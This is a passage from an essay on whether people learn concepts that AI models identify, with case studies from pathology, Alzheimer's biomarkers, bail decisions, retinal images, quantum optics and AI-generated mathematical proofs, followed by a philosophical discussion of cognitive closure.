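While Wulczyn and colleagues were studying their network, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, were developing a very similar idea by looking through a microscope at the edge where a tumour invades healthy tissue. Usually scar-like tissue or inflammation separates the tumour from the fat around it, but sometimes tumour cells touch fat cells directly. The pathologists called such places Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas, or SARIFA. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat. The first study of SARIFA in colon cancer also appeared in 2021.

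Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how closely the machine's feature matches SARIFA by examining the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published. All 25 of the most typical patches met the SARIFA definition, as did 117 of the 175 patches with the feature. None of the 125 patches without the feature did.

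The other 58 patches tell us more about what the computer had found. Many showed a thin layer of other tissue between the tumour and the fat. In some, only mucus from the tumour touched the fat. A few contained no tumour cells next to fat, only inflammation or clusters of nerve cells that look similar. The computer had grouped patches by general appearance, and the group included some that a pathologist would reject.

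The looser grouping might still have captured something useful that the stricter definition misses. To find out, Reitsam and colleagues looked at 138 American patients whose tumours were SARIFA-negative. Forty-five of these tumours had the machine's feature anyway, and those patients did not die significantly sooner than the rest. The machine's feature may therefore predict survival only because it usually includes direct contact. With so few patients, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

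The Augsburg work makes it harder to call the tumour adipose feature a machine-only concept, because at least one group of people was reaching the same idea from experience at about the same time. But since people and the model reached it by such different routes, the feature is very unlikely to be an accident of the Graz slides. Results from other models also support the feature. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) found that a group of patches with fat, inflammation and occasional tumour cells helped to predict whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. That study is only partly independent, because it shared several researchers and the Graz slides with the first one. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a survival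 model from a different research group, which also gave higher risk scores to tumours in contact with fat.

### Do hospitals use it?

Much more evidence now supports the human definition than the machine's. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined the results of earlier studies. Across seven groups totalling 5,932 patients, those whose tumours directly touched fat cells died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those whose tumours did not (95% interval 1.55–2.01). Agreement between pathologists ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 (kappa). They also propose a plainer name, tumour–adipocyte contact.

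All of these studies were of patients whose treatment was already over, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when their doctors know about the contact. Knowing about it would be most likely to help if it showed which patients need chemotherapy. In one Dutch study, chemotherapy was associated with longer survival in patients with direct contact, and with little or no benefit in those without it. This difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and because doctors had chosen who received chemotherapy, the patients who received it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

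In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue sign first discovered by deep learning that had entered routine pathology. In their 2026 review, they still call for studies that follow patients forward in time before anyone decides how useful the contact is in the clinic. Pathologists have learned this concept and researchers in several countries study it, but the profession has not adopted it.

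Hospitals might instead buy software that calculates a risk score from the slides. One commercial product, Histotype Px Colorectal, is already approaching clinical use. A doctor can use its score without learning anything about fat, and the score may be more accurate, since a model can use more than contact with fat. But a score is harder to question. Another pathologist can look at a slide and check whether tumour cells touch fat, but can't check a single number for the whole tumour in the same way. This is a concern because, in the American part of the 2026 study of risk scores, Reitsam and colleagues found that the model put a disproportionate share of Black patients in the high-risk group, although some of the groups were small.

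### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. In January 2026 two companies, Goodfire and Prima Mente, reported that the lengths of these pieces may help detect Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Researchers then used the model's representations to train a classifier to identify patients with Alzheimer's from their blood. The training samples came from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the disease.

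In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, which specialises in studying the inside of neural networks, investigated how the model told patients from healthy people. Probes first showed that the model's last layer contained accurate information about both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but not which of the two the classifier relied on. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and calculated how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length.

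The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to look for tumours, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's, so the model's result suggested a new use for them.

To test the suggestion without the model, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier from seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people, so some would separate patients from healthy people by luck. To filter those out, Goodfire resampled the 81 people 100 times, selected measurements each time, and kept only the 11 that were selected in at least 90 rounds. The classifier combined these 11 into a prediction using logistic regression,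 a standard statistical formula.

Goodfire tried this classifier on 25 people from a separate study and compared it with classifiers built in the same way from other measurements:

| Measurements used | AUC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

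The classifier could not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it probably doesn't respond to every disease that damages the brain.

This result is promising, but a test of only 25 people can't establish that fragment length is a better sign than the older measurements. The interval for length overlaps widely with theirs, and its lower end is barely better than chance. Length might also reflect something other than the disease. For example, the way a laboratory stores and processes blood can change which fragments it finds, which could mislead a classifier if patients' samples were handled differently from healthy people's. Goodfire acknowledges that its methods reveal what drives a model's predictions, and that only further experiments can show whether this is biology or an accident of data collection.

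The companies behind both the discovery and the test have a commercial interest in the method, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a test of the finding. A second page from the company, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, says that experimental validation is under way and that a publication will follow. For now, the model's finding is a hypothesis that anyone with suitable blood samples can check.

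### Faces and judges' decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, investigated what else affects it. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's police photograph alone, using data from about 51,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

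The network used defendants' photographs to predict whom judges would jail. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants it ranked most likely to be jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it ranked least likely. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. The study does not claim that faces reveal who is dangerous. Judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything, and the network's prediction explained 3.3% of the variation in them. That was twice as much as the defendants' age, sex, race, skin colour and other facial features that psychologists had already studied.

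People could not detect what the network had detected. The researchers showed them pairs of real photographs of defendants, asked them to pick the one the judge had jailed, and paid them for each correct guess. They were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though the researchers told them the right answer after every pair.

Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a way to show people what the network was using to predict jail. A common method highlights the parts of an image that affect a prediction most. When they tried it on a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face, and it couldn't show how a face would have to change to look older. They trained a second network to generate realistic police photographs. They then changed an artificial face step by step in whatever direction most increased the predicted chance of jail, while the second network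 kept it looking like a real photograph. This produced pairs of similar faces that differed mainly in what affected the jail prediction.

People who saw these pairs started at slightly better than chance and, with feedback, soon reached almost 70%. They then described in their own words what separated the faces. The researchers left this interpretation to the participants because they might have read their own ideas into the images. Many participants independently named how well groomed the person looked (over 30%, according to Bocconi University). Other people then rated real photographs for grooming, and the ratings matched the network's predictions, so the participants had correctly identified something it used.

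Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the method with new pairs of faces in which grooming stayed the same. This time participants noticed that some faces were wider and fuller, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The jailing rate differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. The main findings also held in 19,009 cases that the researchers had set aside and did not look at until a journal had accepted the paper.

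Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature. But everyone already knows what "well groomed" means, so people learned that a familiar idea affects a decision where nobody had thought to look for it. The 70% figure is for artificial faces in which the network had exaggerated the difference, so it doesn't show that participants became better at predicting what judges would do with real defendants.

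Judges also may not be reacting to these features themselves, since a tidy appearance might go with something else they notice in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that drug use, mental health or poverty explained the link. They also ran an experiment in which people acted as judges and saw criminal records alongside randomly altered faces. Participants chose to jail the less groomed and the less heavy-faced defendants more often. The random changes rule out other explanations within that experiment, but the participants were not judges and were not deciding real cases.

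A court that adopted this finding would want to tell judges about the influence so they could resist it. The study doesn't test whether knowing about it would help them.

### Teaching eye doctors to see sex in the retina

An experiment with eye doctors came closer to testing whether such concepts can be taught. Networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but doctors had never learned to do so. In 2023 Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues studied images showing which parts of the retina affected a network's answer, and proposed 14 differences between men and women. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up in a third. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

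The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or a group of non-experts. Afterwards, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the study compared the doctors' scores with their own earlier ones, as the grandmasters' experiment did.

Doctors don't need a photograph to find out a patient's sex, so they have no reason to use this skill. Sex was convenient for an experiment because the correct answer is known for every photograph. The same steps might work for an unknown sign of disease, but the researchers would need many more patients to decide which of their guesses were right.

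### An idea from a program's quantum experiment

Physicists have turned a computer program's answer into a general idea that they use without the program. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna published Melvin, a program that designs experiments with entangled photons, whose properties are linked. Melvin combined mirrors, beam splitters and other parts at random, calculated what the light would do, and kept the designs that would produce the state the physicists wanted.

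One of Melvin's designs produced a state that Krenn thought its parts could not produce, and he at first suspected a bug. When the physicists worked through the design, they found that it relied on an effect first demonstrated in 1991, though the earlier experiments had been much simpler. If two crystals can each produce a photon, and the photons' paths overlap perfectly, nothing in the experiment records which crystal the photon came from. In 2017 Krenn and colleagues turned this effect into a general method for entangling many photons, which they named entanglement by path identity.

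Suppose that light can reach four detectors, A, B, C and D, and that there is a crystal for each pair of detectors. Each crystal occasionally sends one photon to each of its two detectors. If two crystals fire and all four detectors register a photon, this can have happened in three ways:

| Crystals that fired | State of all four photons |
|---|---|
| AB and CD | 0 |
| AC and BD | 1 |
| AD and BC | 2 |

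The physicists can set up the crystals so that each row gives the photons a different state, as the table shows. Because the paths overlap, nobody can tell which row occurred, and quantum mechanics then requires a combination of all three:

|0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩.

This is an entangled state of four photons, each with three possible values.

The physicists then noticed that they could draw any such experiment as a graph, with a dot for each detector and a line for each crystal. Each row of the table is a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once, which mathematicians call a perfect matching and have long studied. Their results show, for example, that the design does not extend to six photons with three values each. Any three separate matchings on six dots create at least one more, which would add an unwanted term to the state unless another term cancelled it.

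A physicist who knows this can rule out a whole class of experiments on paper, which Melvin's design alone would not have allowed. Laboratories have since demonstrated path identity with several photons. Krenn's later program, Theseus, also uses the idea by searching for experiments in the form of graphs. It removes lines until only the necessary ones remain, which makes the result easier to understand. Specialists in this branch of quantum optics have therefore adopted the concept, but they are a fairly small community.

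Melvin produced one working design, and people found the general rule by asking why it worked. Melvin itself probably never contained the concept, and it wasn't a neural network with a latent space that researchers could search.

### Who formed the concept?

In each of these cases, people formed the concept from something a machine had picked out or produced. The machine came closest to forming the concept itself in colon cancer, where a computer sorted the patches into groups before any pathologist saw them. But pathologists decided what the riskiest group had in common, and the stricter definition from Augsburg now has the most evidence behind it. In the study of judges, volunteers described what they saw in pairs of faces that the machine had produced. In the Alzheimer's study, researchers recognised that nine unnamed features all followed a quantity they already knew how to measure.

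A model can still help by showing people where to look. Pathologists had looked at tumours beside fat for more than a century without treating them as a warning sign, and biologists could measure far more things in a blood sample than anyone can test. But we can't tell from these cases how often people manage to form a concept from what a model points to, because researchers mostly publish the successes, and they have no concept to report when nobody can work out what a model is using.

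Such failures do happen. No one has identified what lets networks recognise a patient's race in X-rays. Krogue and colleagues built a model to predict the spread of colon cancer, and an early version gave higher risk scores to slides scanned after a certain date. Most of the stage II slides used to develop it had been scanned before the stage III slides, so the scan date helped predict whether the cancer had spread. The researchers examined the slides, the scanner's records and their own notes, but never found out what had changed in the images. They had to discard every development slide scanned before that date. They caught the problem only because the model also gave higher scores to later slides from patients whose cancer had not spread.

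## What do mathematicians learn from proofs found by AI?

A doctor who learns a sign of disease from a model may wait years for evidence from patients, but mathematicians can find out much sooner whether an AI system is right. If the system writes its proof in Lean, a computer can check every step, so people can know that the theorem is true without understanding why. The open question is whether they get ideas from the proof that they can use on other problems.

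The geometer William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians are really trying to produce human understanding. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof relied on an enormous computer calculation and was controversial. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes Thurston's explanation that the controversy came from a desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the result. Thurston added that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes, only to find that a list of answers wasn't what they wanted.

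*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the life of a result into five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly sped up the first two. Transfer happens in the middle stages and adoption at the end.

### Hints that people turned into theorems

Mathematicians have also learned from AI systems that proved nothing. In 2021 DeepMind researchers worked with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby on knots. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that depends on how the knot is tangled, from measurements of the curved space around it. They then checked which measurements affected the predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured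 that the signature is roughly half of it. Their first precise version was false, but they proved a corrected one:

|2 × signature − natural slope| ≤ c × V / r³.

Here V is the volume of the space around the knot, r measures how narrow that space is at its narrowest, and c is a fixed number.

A year later, machine learning led to a discovery about elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, number theorists count the solutions using only remainders after division by p, add one for a point at infinity, and subtract the total from p + 1. For this curve and p = 5, there are seven solutions, so the result is 6 − 8 = −2. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple programs could use these results to predict a curve's rank, a measure of how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. To find out why, they and the student Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged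 the results over thousands of curves of the same rank and plotted the averages against p. The averages rose and fell in waves, which the team called murmurations, after the shapes of starling flocks.

In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for similar waves in a related family of functions. The idea has since spread to other number theorists, who have found the waves in further families. As in medicine, though, it was people who formed the concept.

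### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In autumn 2026 AI systems produced complete proofs of famous results, and people absorbed some of them much faster than others. One of the proofs they absorbed fastest concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

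On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic soon released its own. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually drops below any fixed multiple of n. It does so very slowly. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, there is no saving at n = 65,536, and the exponent only falls to n/2 when n has 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm simply tries every choice on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Nobody will ever run it on a problem where it helps, so its value lies in the fact that ETH is false and in the idea behind the algorithm.

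*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes how Anthropic's version saves steps. The algorithm works on a network whose links hold bits. Trying every setting of b bits takes 2^b steps, so each bit adds 1 to the exponent. Each level of the algorithm squares the number of nodes in the network and divides the amount each bit adds by a constant. Starting from 4 nodes, three levels reach 16, 256 and then 65,536. If the constant is √2, the amount per bit falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.5 and then 0.35. The number of levels grows only as log log n, so the total saving is at most about √log n.

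By 28 October, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gave a somewhat slower algorithm. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary refutation, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, also reports a simpler proof a month after the first ones. These simplifications are good evidence of understanding, because people can't safely simplify a proof until they know which parts matter. But this understanding did not come with the original documents. On the preprint server Hexagon, the page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has the label "Human understanding: some parts".

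Researchers quickly began to use the refutation, though some needed to know only that ETH is false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) set out to repair the hundreds or thousands of results that had assumed ETH. They show that an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, can usually replace it. Researchers can make this repair without understanding the AI's algorithm. The older hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are much slower than that, so they don't contradict it. Suppose a researcher has shown how to turn any formula of size s into a scheduling problem of size N = s². ETH would imply that no algorithm for the scheduling problem can take far fewer than 2^√N steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that none can take as few as 2^(N^0.49) steps,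 which is almost as strong a limit.

*Lowered crossover points* applies the same recursion to the harder problem of counting, for every number j, the choices that satisfy exactly j conditions. This refutes a second hypothesis about the difficulty of 3-SAT, although by an older theorem that also follows from the first refutation.

Others have worked out where the idea stops helping, which is part of understanding the concept. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural way to express such a problem as a formula uses about n log n variables. Putting that number into the running time gives an exponent of roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is worse than n.

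These papers don't show what their authors could do without AI. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), which cites the refutations, credits ChatGPT and Claude with helping to explore proof ideas. When mathematicians reuse an AI's idea with an AI's help, it's unclear how much they have learned.

### Results that few people understand

People have understood few of OpenAI's other results so thoroughly. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists a result from 24 November that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, while the best possible method takes about n^2.25. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the best method takes a billion steps instead of a trillion. Anyone can now use that exponent as a fact, but Pagel describes the hundreds of results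 that OpenAI released in 2026 as mostly unintelligible to people. Just under half of them came with Lean proofs.

Tao wrote in August that websites such as the Erdős problems database, which collects open problems, already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check the proof, and some submitters had said they weren't qualified to check it themselves.

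### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released a four-page note and a formal archive of about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, Rubinstein had checked all 175,187 files by computer and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

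Almost nobody could say how the proof worked. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even Alpöge writes in his note that he is presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and that Claude is the expert on some parts. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the event to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison is apt because in both cases people could confirm the answer before they learned an idea from it that they could use.

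The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from some trivial ones. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, which concerns equations over finite number systems. Stepanov limits the number of solutions, N, by building a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated m times. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has zeros at 1 and 2, each repeated three times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so mN ≤ d and

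N ≤ d/m.

Zeros that repeat more often give a better limit. But mathematicians produce and detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

The new proof gets the effect of repeated zeros from a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how the chain does this. Let R be a weighted count of the primes up to x, minus its expected value. The proof applies m lifts to a large family of functions and measures the family's size, S, with a determinant. Leaving out scaling factors and smaller error terms, two separate arguments give

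A − 3L ≤ S ≤ A − mR + L,

where A is a common baseline and L is an error term. The baseline cancels, so mR ≤ 4L and

R ≤ 4L/m.

This has the same form as Stepanov's limit. The proof uses a chain of about √x lifts, a length that Alpöge credits to Claude. At x = 1,000,000, Liu's formula would give a length of 1,024. Since L grows only slightly with x, R is never much more than 1/√x. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line would push R above that limit again and again, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

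*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) identifies the estimate for the primes as the difficult part, since the steps from there to the zeros are well understood. Most of Liu's written proof is devoted to that estimate. Someone who has followed the outline above knows what the chain is for but could not construct one.

Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that he expected most of it to be unnecessary. Other people soon produced shorter versions:

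| Released | Version | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's archive | 17 million lines of Lean | Yes |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | No, it relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau's rewriting, with Anthropic colleagues and Claude | 76,000 lines of Lean, or 300,000 in a readable edition | Yes |
| End of November | Liu's written proof | About 700 pages | Yes |
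| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | Short | No, it leaves out the key estimate |

Sernau's compact edition is over 200 times shorter than the original, and Rubinstein confirmed by computer that it proves the same theorems. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, openly leaves out the bound that makes the proof hard. Similarly, in Rubinstein's guide, people can already explain the analysis around the estimate, but nobody has found a short explanation of the estimate itself. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Many seem to want a person to take them through the proof, as with Feynman's diagrams.

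The idea has already been used to solve new problems. On 29 November, Liu and AxiomMath, a company that develops AI for mathematics, separately released proofs of the hypothesis for two further families of zeta functions. Both used the strategy of theta lifts and determinants but extended it in different ways. This is strong evidence that the strategy is a reusable concept, but weaker evidence that people have learned it. Liu had help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude with drafting, reasoning and checking, so the paper can't show how much of the method a mathematician could now apply alone.

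### Do these proofs give people insight?

Many mathematicians are unhappy with such results even when they accept them as true. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can understand and share. People reading an ordinary proof can in principle check it without trusting anyone and learn the ideas that make the theorem true, but they can do neither with 17 million lines of Lean.

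This is a fair description of the archive, but it was premature as a verdict on the whole episode, because people had a much shorter version within a week and a written one soon after. Pagel's complaint is more precise. She expects the archive to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Researchers face the same problem with AlphaZero's network, although mathematicians have the advantage that every line of a formal proof has an exact meaning.

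AI systems may also write proofs in a way that hides useful ideas. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They scored the overlap between two proofs of the same proposition by dividing the number of sources cited by both by the number cited by either. If one proof cites four sources, another cites three, and two are the same, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Proofs from different runs of one model scored about 0.68 against each other but only 0.37 against the human proofs. About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs.

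Li and colleagues conclude that AI systems tend to build arguments from the ground up instead of using established theorems. If so, readers of their proofs see fewer of the ideas that organise a subject. However, some of the measured difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while human authors often leave basic assumptions unstated. The researchers judged that 87% of the proofs by one model, Claude Fable 5.1, followed the human argument at a different level of detail, and only 7% took a really different route, compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra. Results from Euclid's geometry may also be a poor guide to research mathematics.

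In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests a way to make proofs found by AI easier to understand. In the 1980s he wrote software that shortened computer programs by finding familiar patterns and replacing each with its name. He proposes a similar approach to proofs, measuring each by its length once it can cite a shared library of definitions and theorems. For example, a proof that repeats the same 40-line argument 25 times spends 1,000 lines on it. Stating the argument once and citing it in one line each time takes 65 lines, or 25 if the library already contains the argument.

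This fits the way a concept saves work, and it suggests looking for new concepts among the steps that a formal proof uses many times but mathematicians have never named. But length can't be the only measure. The readable edition of Sernau's proof is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need names, comments and intermediate steps that a proof checker doesn't. A library also helps only readers who know what is in it.

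The mathematician David Bessis thinks the argument over proofs overlooks the hard part of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes one of his best results, which was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing a language to state it in. That language later became part of a 700-page book. One of the definitions also helped him settle a famous conjecture, for which he got far more credit. He fears that AI could take over the part of mathematics that earns jobs and prizes while hardly touching the part that matters most.

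But Bessis's career also shows why theorems matter. His definition proved useful when it helped settle a problem that people had failed to solve without it. If an AI system's theorem comes from a new idea, mathematicians can test the idea in the same way. The theta lifts have begun to pass that test. People also defined the natural slope because a machine had given them a reason to.

Some mathematicians who use the models accept much of the criticism without dismissing the results. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not a main theorem. He says that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof explains nothing, though he would still regard the work as unfinished until he understood why the statement is true. In his experience, the models show little sign of sustained theory-building,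 and they explain elementary details at length while mentioning the key point of an argument only in passing.

Better writing would solve only part of this problem. Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. He recalls struggling in frustration through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, and says he learned how Bourgain thought from papers like it. If an AI system makes every step look equally easy, its proof could be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Similarly, in the circuit experiment, language models preferred explanations that turned out not to help people.

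The number of new results is also a problem. When his students told him that ETH had been disproved, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues were still struggling to digest earlier results. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for explaining results and less for proving them first. Students at Caltech have made a similar change to a contest they had planned, in which teams would use AI to solve open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that after thousands of people signed a letter against the contest, the organisers and their critics agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate on the organisers' list is a human-written proof from 1963 that is more than 250 pages long, fills an entire journal issue, and is still hard for mathematicians to understand.

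## Could some machine concepts be impossible for people to learn?

A machine's concept could be impossible for people to learn in principle, so that no teaching would ever work, or only in practice, because learning it would take more memory or time than anyone has. Most arguments about limits in principle come from philosophers who were thinking about physics, language or consciousness, not AI.

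### Are some truths beyond the human mind?

Rats never learn to run a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers, however long they train. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) that people must have similar limits. The genes that make an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, he thinks, whatever makes some ideas easy for people must make others impossible for them to grasp.

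In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. A mind may still notice that something needs explaining even if it is closed to the explanation. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form the concept of that property.

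The physicist David Deutsch rejects such limits on what people can understand in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world has no explanation, and he considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural.

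Neither half of this argument is convincing. A computer can carry out steps for someone who doesn't understand them. One reader of the post remarks that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic but would have no idea why, so the child would learn a procedure without learning the concept. And an explanation that people can't grasp need not be supernatural, just as electrons aren't supernatural because monkeys can't grasp them. Chomsky adds that an endless search for better explanations could still miss some, just as an endless list of English sentences would include no Greek ones.

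Chomsky and McGinn's view also has a weakness, because we can't determine from biology where the limits of human understanding are. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues against Deutsch that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. But people play chess and study prime numbers, even though natural selection didn't design them to do those things either.

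Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses the ability to produce a true theory with the ability to grasp it intuitively. Feeling baffled is evidence only that people lack an intuitive grasp. Chomsky's own account of Newton illustrates the difference. Newton and the leading physicists of his day thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. Physicists used his theory anyway and eventually stopped asking for a mechanism they could picture.

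People can print out a neural network's weights, which completely and accurately describe what it does, and still not understand it. A player who could reliably use one of AlphaZero's concepts in new positions would have learned it, even if the concept never felt natural. Showing that people can't learn a concept would require ruling out every possible way of teaching it, and a failed experiment rules out only one.

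### Could a machine's concepts be untranslatable?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that two groups could think so differently that nothing either said would translate into the other's language.

His argument starts from how people interpret one another. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar kind of boat, the friend probably uses the word differently and isn't mistaken about the boat. We need to know what speakers believe to work out what they mean, and vice versa. We can only begin by assuming that they are right about most things and matching their sentences to what we think is true. If this failed for every sentence, we would have no reason to think that they were speaking a language.

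AlphaZero doesn't speak, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. Researchers attribute concepts to it based on the moves it chooses and how its internal numbers affect those moves. But they too rely on common ground, namely the rules of chess and AlphaZero's goal. If a network's outputs had no known purpose, nobody could tell whether it had strange concepts or none.

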